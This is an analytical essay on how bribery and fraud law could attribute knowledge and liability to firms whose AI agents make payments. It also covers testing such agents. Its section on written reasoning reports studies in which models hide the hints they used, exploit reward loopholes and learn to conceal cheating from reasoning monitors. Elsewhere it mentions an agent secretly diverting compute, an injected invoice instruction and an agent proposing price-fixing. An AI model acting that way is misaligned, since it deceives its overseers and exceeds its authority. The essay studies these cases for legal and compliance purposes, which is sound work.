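English criminal law traditionally attributed a guilty state of mind to a company only if somebody senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" had that state of mind. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a store advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced packs had run out, because its manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the store manager was "another person", and Tesco won. This approach favours large companies, whose directors seldom know what happens in a particular shop.

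*Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995) was more flexible. New Zealand law required investors to disclose a substantial stake in a listed company as soon as they knew they had one. Two of Meridian's investment managers bought such a stake without telling its board. Lord Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council in London, asked whose knowledge the statute was meant to count. He concluded that the knowledge of the manager who made the purchase counted, because otherwise a company would benefit from having a board that paid as little attention as possible. This is very close to DeMott's reason for imputation. But English courts have been reluctant to take the same approach to serious crimes. In 2018 judges dismissed fraud charges against Barclays partly because its board had not given even the chief executive full authority over the deal.

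The senior-manager rule that took effect in December 2023 was a response to such cases. It covers people who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, including many executives below the board, and it has applied to bribery from the start. Hogan Lovells' *Global Bribery, Investigations, and Enforcement Outlook* (2026) lists it among the changes that have increased the risks for companies. A government bill introduced in February 2025 was meant to extend the rule from economic crimes to all offences.

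An AI agent might run purchasing for an entire division, which sounds like a senior manager's job, but the statute defines a senior manager as an "individual". A court that followed *Meridian* might more easily attribute knowledge to the firm under a disclosure statute, by asking whose knowledge should count as the firm's when software made the purchase.

### When only the software has the fact

American courts have not directly decided how agency doctrines apply to AI agents, as Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* points out. A court could treat the note about the director's brother in three ways.

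A court could hold that software knows nothing, so there is nothing to impute to the firm. This would follow from the view, shared by the Restatement and Kleinberger (2011), that a program cannot be an agent. The court would then look for a person who knew, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute about cryptocurrency. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's exchange cut off its normal supply of prices. A trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken. No person had taken part in the trades, so the court asked what the programmer had known between writing the program and the trades taking place. He had not foreseen that anyone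 would trade at that price by mistake, so the argument failed.

That approach suits a program that does exactly what its author specified. But neither an AI agent's developer nor the manager who told the agent to win contracts has heard of the consultancy, so a court that considered only what they knew would nearly always find that nobody knew. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how to treat a program that might be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance, who dissented on appeal, would have asked what an honest trader would have realised on learning of the trades. For the scanner company, the equivalent question would be what an honest manager would have understood from reading the agent's notes.

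Alternatively, a court could treat the note like an unread document in the company's files, which shows what the company could have found out. Venable warns that prompts and logs may later support allegations of willful blindness, though its example concerns patents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without approval, whether or not they know of the use. Showing that directors ought to have known may be enough for a negligence claim. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, reports that most of a group of lawyers thought contract and negligence law could deal with many AI cases, although claimants might struggle to prove the facts. But under the FCPA, an unread document helps a prosecutor only if there is also evidence of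 why nobody read it.

The remaining possibility is to impute the note's contents to the firm as if a human agent had known them. Mihailis Diamantis argues for something similar in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He thinks the law must sometimes treat corporations as knowing information stored on their servers and intending what their automated systems decide. His argument draws on a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, just as other people believe what they remember. An AI agent relies on its stored memory much as Otto relies on his notebook, but nobody relies on an unopened archive in that way.

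This treatment needs a limit. If the source of an agent's knowledge is irrelevant, as most American courts hold, then a company whose agent runs on a model trained on much of the public web would be treated as knowing an absurd amount. The rule about forgotten facts suggests that a court could impute only what was in the text the model was processing when it acted. A court can often check this in logs, but it has no such record of what a sales representative remembered.

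| Where the fact was when the agent paid | If software knows nothing | If the record is like a document | If the rule for human agents applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the notes the agent was working from | The company does not know | It could have known | It knows |
| In the agent's stored memory, but not retrieved | Does not know | Could have known | Does not know, unless the court presumes that the agent remembered |
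| Not stated anywhere, but the agent had seen that the consultancy uses the director's home address | Does not know | Could have worked it out | Has reason to know |
| In an email archive that the agent never opened | Does not know | Could have known | Does not know |

With that limit, the rule for human agents seems the best of the three for civil claims, because it is the only one under which a company gains nothing by not reading its agent's notes. The rule would be harder to apply in a bribery prosecution, because the FCPA's definition of knowing refers to a person's awareness, and a criminal court would probably want Congress to say that software can count as a person for this purpose. Even then, the note would be evidence only of knowledge, and the prosecutor would still have to prove corrupt intent.

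### Software that acts against its firm

The exception in section 5.04 applies to an agent who acts against the principal, "solely for the agent's own purposes or those of another person". Courts interpret it narrowly. In *Kirschner v KPMG LLP* (2010), the New York Court of Appeals required that the agent have "totally abandoned" the company's interests, and it distinguished defrauding a company from defrauding others for the company's benefit. It did not count harm caused by the fraud's discovery, because counting it would let a company disown almost any fraud once it was discovered. A bribe that wins the scanner company a contract is for the company's benefit, even if the fine later exceeds the profit.

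Although an AI agent has no money of its own, it can use the company's resources for something the company does not want. The IMDA paper mentions an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If such an agent also hid the diversion from its deployer, the deployer could reasonably argue that the agent's records should not count as the deployer's knowledge. But the deployer would then be conceding, as with the frolic defence, that software can have purposes.

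The words "another person" fit more easily when, for example, an instruction that a supplier has hidden in an invoice makes the agent overpay and omit the overcharge from its report. DeMott gives a human equivalent in which the seller of a property bribes the buyer's agent not to mention someone else's claim on the property. The law does not impute the agent's knowledge to the buyer, because the agent kept quiet as a result of the seller's bribe and not any incentive the buyer had created.

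A company may be liable to outsiders who acted in good faith even when its agent acted against its interests. The Ninth Circuit's *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation* (2015) concerned a chief executive who moved $120 million of the company's assets to outside accounts while assuring investors that all was well. The court imputed his intent to defraud to the company, even though it was his victim, because the investors had relied on statements he made with apparent authority. On the same reasoning, an honest hospital could hold the scanner company responsible for lies told by a hijacked agent, but a director who took a bribe could not, because he did not act in good faith. It is less clear that a prosecutor could use this rule, since the state did not rely on anything the agent said.

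### Firms that keep no records

If an agent's logs count as the knowledge of the company that deploys it, the company has a reason not to keep them. Suppose a bribery claim against the company has a 60 percent chance of success with complete logs and a 20 percent chance without them, and that losing costs $10 million. The expected cost is $6 million with logs and $2 million without them, so keeping no logs saves the company $4 million on average.

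Courts already face a similar problem with human agents, who often benefit from claiming to have forgotten something. Some courts presume that an agent still remembered a recently learned fact, while others require the outsider to prove it. DeMott prefers the presumption. A civil court could similarly presume that missing notes contained whatever the AI agent had recently looked up, unless the company had an innocent reason for not keeping them. That would remove most of the $4 million advantage. A criminal court could not presume this, because the prosecution must prove its case, but it could treat a suspicious deletion as evidence of deliberate avoidance.

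Going without records also creates practical problems for a company. An agent with no memory cannot look up what a supplier charged last month, and a company with no logs will struggle to find out why its agent ordered 500 detectors instead of 50. These problems will discourage some companies from going without records, though probably not one that expects the logs to contain evidence of bribes.

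### What an agent's written reasoning proves

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A prosecutor who found "pay the brother, the director will be grateful" in an agent's notes would want to show it to a jury, but experiments suggest that such text can be an unreliable account of why a model acted.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole earned undeserved rewards. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2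 percent of the time. An agent's failure to mention the director's brother is therefore weak evidence that the relationship played no part.

Training can make an agent's records even less complete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model heavily for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning but kept doing it. A developer that trains its agent to keep notes free of any mention of bribery could likewise remove the evidence of bribes without preventing them.

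Written reasoning seems more informative when the task is difficult. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when they needed to write out the steps to do it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar difference with exam questions. On easy questions, a model's internal activity often revealed its final answer long before the written reasoning did, while on hard ones the writing followed the model's progress more closely. If this holds in business, an agent's notes would reveal more about a commission routed through three companies than about a single approved invoice. Models also sometimes record misconduct openly. In Li and colleagues' vending-machine study, the agent that proposed fixing prices had listed the approach among its tasks for the day.

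Imputation depends on what the agent knew, not on why it acted, so these findings weaken it less than one might expect. If a search of the company register returned the brother's name, the search log proves that the agent had the name, whatever the model wrote afterwards. The model's own remarks need more caution, because a remark such as "The owner may be related to the director" could be a guess, and models sometimes invent facts.

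Written reasoning is least reliable as evidence of motive, but an expert could run a test on an AI agent that no court could run on a sales representative. The expert could give the same model the same task again, with and without the brother's name in its input. Because models do not always act the same way twice, the expert would need to run each version many times. If the agent paid the consultancy in 90 of 100 runs with the name and 10 of 100 without it, the relationship very probably influenced the payment, even if the notes never mentioned it. The test is possible only if the developer still has that version of the model and the deployer has kept the agent's original instructions and inputs.

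## Holding the firm liable without proof of knowledge

A prosecutor who cannot show that anyone at the scanner company knew about a bribe can still pursue the company in two ways. Section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act punishes a company for failing to prevent bribery, and the FCPA's accounting provisions penalise listed companies for inaccurate records and weak controls. Lawmakers wrote both with human employees and intermediaries in mind, but the accounting provisions fit AI agents much better than section 7 does.

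### What the prosecution must prove under section 7

Under the *Bribery Act 2010*, the prosecution must prove that a person associated with the company bribed somebody, intending to win or keep business or a business advantage for the company.

An associated person is one who "performs services for or on behalf of" the company. The court decides this from all the circumstances, not just the label in the contract, and presumes that an employee qualifies unless the company shows otherwise. It must disregard the bribe itself in deciding this. A company that paid a shell consultancy might argue that, without the bribe, the consultancy performed no services. The prosecution would reply that the company hired it to help win a contract, which is a service.

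The bribe must amount to an offence under section 1 or section 6 of the Act. Section 1 covers payments meant to make someone in the public or private sector do their job improperly. Section 6 covers payments meant to influence a foreign official in order to win business, and doesn't require the official to do anything improper. If the money goes to someone else, such as the hospital director's brother, section 6 applies only if the official requested, agreed to or acquiesced in the payment.

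Section 7 can apply even if the briber has not been convicted and has no connection with the UK. But *The Bribery Act 2010*, the Ministry of Justice's March 2011 guidance, confirms that the prosecution must prove the underlying bribery offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The briber must have intended to benefit the company, but the company's managers need not have wanted the bribe or known about it, and the bribe need not have succeeded. Ultra Electronics, a British defence supplier, accepted responsibility in May 2026 for failing to prevent bribery over three contracts that it had sought through agents. Ultra never won the two Algerian contracts, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*.

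### The defence of adequate procedures

The company has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it had "adequate procedures", so it loses if the evidence about them is evenly split. In an FCPA bribery case, by contrast, uncertainty about what a manager knew helps the company.

Under the Ministry of Justice guidance, a bribe does not prove that a company's procedures were inadequate, since no procedures can prevent all bribery. The guidance explains that the Act is not aimed at well-run companies that suffer an isolated incident. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 wanted the guidance to make clear that "adequate" means no more than reasonable in the circumstances. The committee also asked for more examples of procedures likely to provide a good defence, according to the law firm Fieldfisher, which had given the committee its views.

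The government's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance* page lists six principles. Procedures should be proportionate to the company's risks and size, and top management should be committed to them. The company should assess its bribery risks, carry out due diligence on the people who act for it, communicate its rules, including through training, and monitor and review how well its procedures work. Departing from the guidance does not create a presumption that a company's procedures are inadequate, and the court decides each case on its facts.

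### How companies have fared with the defence

Only one company, Skansen Interiors, is known to have put the defence to a jury, and it lost. It was a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff in a single open-plan office. Its managing director paid a project manager at a property company around £10,000, and tried to pay another £29,000, in connection with office contracts worth £6 million. The firm investigated, went to the police and handed over even its confidential legal documents. Prosecutors still charged it, though it had been dormant since 2014 and had no assets.

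Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) sets out Skansen's defence that a small firm did not need sophisticated arrangements. Skansen had general policies requiring honesty, financial controls on invoices and standard contract terms, and it had caught one payment before the money left. But it had no separate anti-bribery policy when the bribes took place, no proper training and nobody responsible for compliance. Prosecutors treated the firm's later, more detailed policy as an admission that the old one was deficient. The jury convicted in February 2018. Because the firm had no assets to pay a fine, the court imposed an absolute discharge, a conviction without punishment.

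A deployer whose only safeguard is a standing instruction to "act ethically" would be in much the same position as Skansen. Its position might be worse, because the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that such general reminders do little to make newer models honest. Skansen's argument about the payment it caught may be stronger for a deployer that can produce a complete log of the payments its system blocked.

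The verdict gives other companies little guidance, since juries do not explain their decisions. Most companies have avoided trial. The construction consultancy Sweett pleaded guilty to the section 7 offence and paid a £1.4 million fine and more than £850,000 in confiscated gains. The oil-services company Petrofac pleaded guilty to seven counts in 2021. Ultra made a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the case if the company meets conditions approved by a judge. It will pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs.

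The next test may be a case about intermediaries. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, charged United Insurance Brokers Limited with failing to prevent bribery in Ecuador between October 2013 and March 2016. The broker arranged reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for state companies there. In *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* (2025), the SFO alleges that the broker received $6.2 million in commission on contracts worth $38 million. About $3 million of this allegedly went to US-based intermediaries, who are accused of using it to bribe an official.

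Insurance Business' *UIBL faces SFO corporate bribery case over Ecuador contracts* reports that the broker has emphasised that the allegations concern outside intermediaries, not its own staff. That would matter a great deal if the law required knowledge, but it is not a defence to a section 7 charge if the intermediaries were performing services for the broker. The dispute would then be over whether the intermediaries paid bribes and whether the broker's procedures were adequate.

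In June 2025 a court set the trial for June 2027 (Coyle, 2025, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*). It would be the first SFO case under section 7 to go before a jury (the Crown Prosecution Service brought the case against Skansen). The trial would start more than eleven years after the last alleged bribe. If a case about an AI agent took as long, the developer would probably have withdrawn the agent's underlying model long before the trial.

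### Fraud, Australia and the European Union

Britain has extended the model to other crimes. Since September 2025 a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or, in some circumstances, its clients. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024) defines a large organisation as one that meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Section 7 has no such threshold, so a firm of 30 people could be convicted under it. The defence to the fraud offence also differs slightly, in that the organisation must prove that its procedures were reasonable or that it was unreasonable to expect any.

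This offence may matter more than section 7 for AI agents, because researchers have seen such agents lie much more often than bribe. The frauds it covers include false representation and false accounting. If a scanner company's salesperson dishonestly tells a hospital that a scanner has passed a safety test, the company is liable even if no manager knew about the lie, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

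Nick Ephgrave, who directed the SFO until March 2026, was keen to use the offence and wanted someone to "feel the bite" (Warlow, 2026, *What Is To Come From The SFO In 2026*). A government assessment, however, had described cultural change as the main aim. Warlow adds that judges have given companies no meaningful guidance on what "reasonable procedures" means. A similar offence on tax evasion dates from 2017, but its first prosecution, of the accounting firm Bennett Verby, is not due for trial until September 2027 (MLex, *Bennett Verby faces 2027 trial*).

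Australia's version, in force since September 2024, covers only the bribery of foreign officials. A company commits the offence if an "associate" bribes an official for the company's profit or gain, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures. Associates include officers, employees, agents, contractors, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the company. The maximum fine was over A$31 million when the law took effect, and it can be higher for a company that gained a lot from the bribe.

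In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text of an EU anti-corruption directive, which member states must write into national law. Under it, a company is liable if someone in a leading position commits a corruption offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allowed somebody under the company's authority to do so. The prosecution has to show that supervision was poor, whereas in Britain and Australia the company has to show that its procedures were good. A firm that kept no records of how it supervised its agent would usually be better off under the EU rule.

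### The FCPA's accounting provisions

The SEC can enforce the FCPA's rules on books and internal controls without identifying a bribe or a briber. The controls must cover access to assets as well as payments, and a company must periodically compare its records with its actual assets. The books and controls rules both set a standard of reasonableness, meaning what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs".

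The SEC used both rules against the software company Oracle in 2012. Oracle's Indian subsidiary sold to government customers through distributors. According to the SEC's complaint, between 2005 and 2007 some of the subsidiary's employees had distributors hold back about $2.2 million of what customers paid, and this money never appeared on Oracle's books. In one deal from May 2006, a ministry paid $3.9 million. The distributor sent Oracle $2.1 million and kept $151,000 for its own services. Oracle's employees told the distributor to hold the remaining sum, about $1.7 million, for "marketing development". They later gave the distributor invoices from supposed vendors who had done no work.

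The SEC alleged that the arrangement created a risk of bribery or embezzlement, and that Oracle had failed to check whether distributors' margins were too large. It did not allege that any of this money reached an official. The SEC charged Oracle even though employees had hidden the money from the parent company. Oracle paid a $2 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Its annual revenue was then about $37 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly half an hour's sales. In 2022 it paid about $23 million to settle further SEC charges over funds held by distributors and others, again including some in India.

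The Oracle case was civil. In civil cases the SEC does not have to prove that the company intended to keep bad records or even knew it was doing so. A federal court in Georgia held this in *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments* (1983). The company, a rare-coin dealer, let a single employee value a coin, write the cheque to buy it, enter it in stock and sell it. An AI agent that finds a supplier, places the order, checks the invoice and releases the payment combines duties in the same way. Dividing the work between two agents might not help much if both run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

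Criminal liability under the accounting provisions is narrower. In 1988 Congress limited it to those who knowingly falsify records, circumvent the controls or fail to set them up. Prosecutors seeking a conviction therefore again have to prove knowledge.

### Testing both routes on an AI agent

Whether a person or an AI agent made the payment makes little difference to a civil accounting claim. If the scanner company's agent sends $15,000 to the brother's consultancy and records it as payment for "market research" that nobody did, the record is false. If the agent could choose the payee and release the money without any check, the SEC can argue that the controls were inadequate. The company cannot improve its position by not reading the logs, because a failure to review payments is evidence of weak controls.

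The accounting provisions have other limits. They apply to companies that have securities registered in the United States or must file reports with the SEC, so they don't cover a private company that deploys the same agent. They require only reasonable controls, which may protect a company whose agent gets one payment in 50,000 wrong. They also concern money and records. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that SolarWinds, a hacked software company, had broken the controls rule through poor cybersecurity. He held that the rule covers only financial accounting controls. A company whose AI agent lies to a customer about a safety test may therefore break no accounting rule.

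A more basic problem is that section 7 requires "a person" who performs services. In British statutes "person" includes companies and unincorporated associations, as the Ministry of Justice guidance notes, but software is neither. Even if Parliament declared that an AI agent could be an associated person, a prosecution would fail, because the associated person must have committed a bribery offence. Sections 1 and 6 depend on what the briber intended, knew or believed, and no British court appears to have found that software can have the necessary state of mind. The fraud offence, the Australian offence and the EU directive have the same two gaps. The British fraud offence covers false accounting, but false accounting also requires a dishonest person, so it cannot serve the same purpose as the American civil rules.

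These gaps arise when the AI agent makes the corrupt offer itself. Much foreign bribery, however, passes through a human intermediary, who can be the person section 7 requires. If the scanner company's AI agent hires a consultant who bribes the director to win the company business, the consultant is performing services for the company. The company is then liable unless its procedures were adequate, even though software chose the consultant and no manager had heard of him.

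Buying the agent as a service doesn't close this gap. Under the Home Office guidance on the fraud offence, someone who provides services *for or on behalf of* an organisation is an associated person, but someone who provides services *to* it, such as an outside lawyer, is not. A vendor that only licenses software to the scanner company is therefore probably not an associated person. A vendor that runs purchasing negotiations in the company's name probably is, but the prosecution would still have to find somebody at the vendor who intended the bribe.

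### Closing the gap

In plain words, an amendment to section 7 could be:

> A company is guilty of failing to prevent bribery if software acting for it, or for a person associated with it, does something that would have been bribery for the company's benefit if a person with the same information had done it. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such conduct.

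Because the comparison is with a person, the court no longer needs the two missing elements, an associated person and a guilty mind. "The same information" means what was in front of the software when it acted, including its instructions. If the agent's notes recorded that the consultancy belonged to the director's brother and did no work, and that the director would award the contract in return, the court would ask whether a person who knew all this and made the payment would have been bribing the director. The company would still have its defence.

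| What happens | Section 7 now | With the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A sales manager tells the company's AI agent to bribe the director, and it does | Applies, through the manager | Applies |
| The AI agent hires a consultant, who bribes the director without any manager knowing | Applies, through the consultant | Applies |
| The AI agent offers the director money, and no human intends it | Does not apply | Applies |
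| A sales agency's AI agent offers the director money for the company's benefit, and nobody at the agency intends it | Does not apply | Applies |
| An outsider hijacks the AI agent and makes it pay a bribe that benefits only the outsider | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The main argument for the amendment is that a company should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, which is also the argument behind Diamantis's proposal on algorithms. At present, if an AI agent replaces the scanner company's sales representative and offers the director money, section 7 no longer applies, although the hospital and the rival bidders suffer the same harm.

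The technique has precedents in British law. Section 7 already covers people who "would be" guilty of bribery if the Act's rules on connection with the UK did not apply to them. It also used to be unclear whether anyone could commit fraud by deceiving a machine, since a machine has no mind to deceive. Parliament therefore provided in the Fraud Act 2006 that a false statement can count even if someone submits it to a system that responds without human intervention. However, that provision deals with lies told to machines, and the offence still requires a dishonest person.

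The most serious objection is that a failure-to-prevent offence blames a company for somebody else's crime. Under section 7 as it stands, the company failed to stop a person who chose to bribe. Under the amendment, a company might be convicted because its software malfunctioned, even though nobody did anything wrong. A criminal conviction seems a heavy response to that, and lawmakers could have a regulator fine the company instead. This objection would be decisive if the company had no defence. With the defence, the company is at fault for giving software the power to pay people without taking adequate steps to prevent bribes, just as it would be if it had given that power to a representative.

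The comparison with a person is also imprecise. A person who sends a hospital director a $300 hamper may mean it as thanks or as a bribe, and the law distinguishes the two by the sender's intent. An imaginary person with the same information as the agent could have intended either. The prosecution should fail in such cases, because it would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the payment would have been a bribe. The amendment would then catch blatant offers but miss many subtle ones. Repeating the task with altered inputs, as an expert might do to test an agent's motive, could help in some cases between these extremes.

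Companies would object that they cannot know what counts as adequate procedures for an AI agent. In the fifteen years Section 7 has been in force, there has been only one jury verdict on what its defence requires of organisations that act through people. Companies using AI agents would have no verdict to guide them, and they would have to prove that their procedures were adequate. A cautious company might give up useful software to avoid the risk, and a small one might not be able to afford the checks that a bank could. An agent that makes thousands of offers a week also creates far more occasions for an offence than a sales representative does.

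No authority appears to have brought a bribery case over an AI agent's conduct, so legislating now could also be premature. But criminal statutes do not normally apply to conduct before they came into force, so if Parliament acts only after the first scandal, the amendment will not cover the company responsible.

The case for closing the gap seems stronger, at least for a legislature that has already chosen failure-to-prevent offences. Whether they are the best rule for AI agents is a separate question. Uncertainty about procedures is a good reason to delay enforcement until companies have guidance. The Home Office published guidance on the fraud offence ten months before the offence took effect, and Parliament could require at least as much notice here. It could also exempt smaller firms, as the fraud offence does, although a small firm can now run an AI agent that contacts as many officials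 as a large sales department would.

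## Checking an AI agent for red flags before and during use

No court has yet ruled on how much checking is enough when a company deploys an AI agent. For human intermediaries, the American authorities have published the steps they expect a company to take and a list of red flags, which are facts that should make a careful company suspect misconduct and inquire further. Most of this advice is also useful for AI agents, which a company can test in ways that a human consultant would not accept.

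### The steps for a human consultant

The Department of Justice's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* describes a hypothetical case in which an American company wants a $50 million contract with the immigration ministry of a country with a high risk of corruption. A local businessman, who says he has strong ties to political leaders, offers to help for a monthly retainer and 3 percent of the contract. Nothing about this is illegal. But the company has never used him before, and the agreement requires only his "best efforts", so he needs more checking than a supplier of ordinary goods would.

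Before hiring an intermediary, a company should establish why it needs him and use background checks and references to look into his qualifications, reputation and relationships with officials. The contract should describe the work, and his pay should match that work and local rates. The authorities also suggest requiring supporting documents before each payment and having a right to audit him, which the company should use. After he starts, the company should keep monitoring him. It may need to repeat the background check, train him again and ask him to certify each year that he has complied with the law.

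Each step has a rough equivalent for an AI agent. If the scanner company wants an agent mainly to answer distributors' enquiries faster, the agent has no business reason to pay anybody, so the company can leave out payment authority. Instead of asking for references, the company can ask which tasks the developer has tested the agent on. The agent's goal is the nearest equivalent to the consultant's pay, and its permissions and the company's contract with the vendor are equivalent to the consultant's terms. The vendor contract could require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to allow outside testing. To make renewal more than a formality, the company could have the agent's permissions expire every six months unless somebody approves them again.

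If the agent can hire people, the company also has to check whoever the agent hires. A consultant found by software is no less risky than any other, and an agent could sign up twenty consultants before a compliance officer had looked into one. Restricting the agent to intermediaries the company has already approved deals with this fairly well, but slows the agent down somewhat.

### Red flags for software

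The first eight rows of the table list the official red flags for third parties. The rows on reputation and certification come from the authorities' due-diligence steps, and the last three rows are new.

| Red flag in a human intermediary | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive commission | Payments nobody can explain, or a sales target that honest selling could not meet | Partly, since the agent keeps no money |
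| Unreasonably large discount to a distributor | Discounts to one buyer far above what staff give on similar orders | Well |
| Vaguely described services | An open-ended goal such as "win the contract", with no limits on method | Well |
| Consultant works in a different line of business | An agent that the developer tested for customer service now negotiates with ministries | Well |
| Related or close to the official | None for the software itself | No counterpart |
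| Official asked for this intermediary | Official insists on a particular AI vendor or payment platform | Partly, since it concerns the vendor |
| Offshore shell company | Vendor with no identifiable staff, office or developer | Partly, since it concerns the vendor |
| Wants payment to an offshore account | Agent changes a payee's bank details to an account in an unrelated country | Well |
| Poor reputation | None that is reliable, because a new model has no record | No counterpart |
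| Refuses to certify compliance | Vendor refuses to share test results or allow testing | Well |
| (new) | The vendor has changed the model version and nobody has retested the agent | New |
| (new) | The agent can pay anyone, or pay without a limit | New |
| (new) | Logs are missing or incomplete | New |

In a bribery scheme, a consultant's commission provides both the motive and the money for the bribe. With an AI agent, the target creates the pressure and the budget supplies the money, and different managers may set them. A company can compare the target with what its staff have achieved. If the agent has to sell 40 percent more scanners than the best sales team ever did, at the same prices, the company should ask how the agent is expected to do it.

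Instructions to behave well do not cancel out a target like that. The SEC has compared this to a college football coach who is told that his players' graduation rates matter but whose contract depends on winning. A company puts its AI agent in a similar position if it tells the agent to obey the law and then keeps whichever version sells the most.

An AI agent has an advantage over a local consultant because it has no relatives at the ministry, but the vendor's owner might. If a ministry insists that the scanner company license a particular purchasing agent, and the licence costs five times the usual price, the fee could be a bribe even if the software works perfectly.

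A company can check a consultant's reputation with former clients, sometimes going back twenty years. It is difficult to find a substitute for this check when an agent runs on a model that may have come out last month. Published test results help a little, but they depend heavily on the settings, and a vendor can replace the model behind an agent with one that behaves very differently without renaming the product.

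A red flag can also become evidence of knowledge. Several flags about one consultancy might make a manager aware of a high probability that it pays bribes. The three new flags are weaker evidence of knowledge, because missing logs or a broad payment authority make any bribe easier without pointing to a particular one. They are more useful to a prosecutor arguing that the company had poor controls.

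### What the Justice Department asks about AI

Prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme partly by the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024). They consider whether the company has assessed how AI could affect its ability to comply with criminal law, whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, and what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess AI. An agent that pays one false invoice in 2,000 may look bad by itself, but that rate is an improvement if the accounts staff used to pay one in 500. To make that comparison, the company has to measure the staff's error rate before it replaces them.

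On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors a memorandum about companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memo calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a term the department had told its employees to adopt in October under an order from President Trump (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The memo's definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026).

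Under the memo, the elements of an offence, including knowledge and intent, are the same when a company uses AI. A system's unexpected behaviour does not by itself make the company criminally liable. Someone responsible must have had the state of mind that the offence requires, which can include willful blindness. Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient without proving that anyone knew of a crime, but misconduct does not by itself prove that a compliance programme was ineffective.

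A company's checks therefore matter mostly when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, on what terms to settle and how large a penalty to seek. For delegated work, the memo tells prosecutors to ask what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls suited the risks. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that telling a system to "follow the law" and restricting its technical permissions are not enough by themselves. The dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest the same.

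The memo creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular test or record-keeping method, and the department may revise it. A company therefore cannot rely on a fixed checklist to stay safe. In the Department of Justice (2026) announcement, Stephen Weiss, co-chair of its AI task force, advised companies to define what agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

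### Testing before deployment

A useful test gives the agent its real instructions, tools and sales target, but simulates the counterparties and payments. A hospital director might hint in one scenario that a donation would help, and in another recommend a consultancy with no staff. Some scenarios should involve an honest consultancy charging a fair price, to identify agents that avoid bribery only by refusing to pay anybody, which would make them useless. The scenarios should also vary what the counterparty calls the payment, how far the agent is behind its target and how long it has dealt with the same partner, since experiments suggest that such details affect behaviour.

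Suppose the scanner company runs 3,000 realistic tests and finds no violations. If the agent's true misconduct rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit. A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about ten violations in 10,000 transactions. That limit would be about 100 violations after 300 clean tests and about one after 30,000.

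The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, but it could also be above the limit if the tests are poor. If a company writes 30 scenarios and changes the names a hundred times, its 3,000 results may give little more information than 30 tests would, and 30 clean tests are consistent with a misconduct rate of almost 10 percent. Missed violations also raise the limit. If the person or program marking the tests misses one violation in five, 3,000 apparently clean results support a limit of about 0.125 percent.

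The company also needs to know whether it has measured bribes per opportunity or bribes per transaction. If all 3,000 tests offered the agent an opportunity to pay a bribe, 0.1 percent is a limit per opportunity. In real business, perhaps 1 transaction in 20 offers one, so the agent would pay at most about one bribe in 20,000 transactions, assuming that it never creates an opportunity itself. Tests that offer such opportunities are more informative than the same number of routine purchases.

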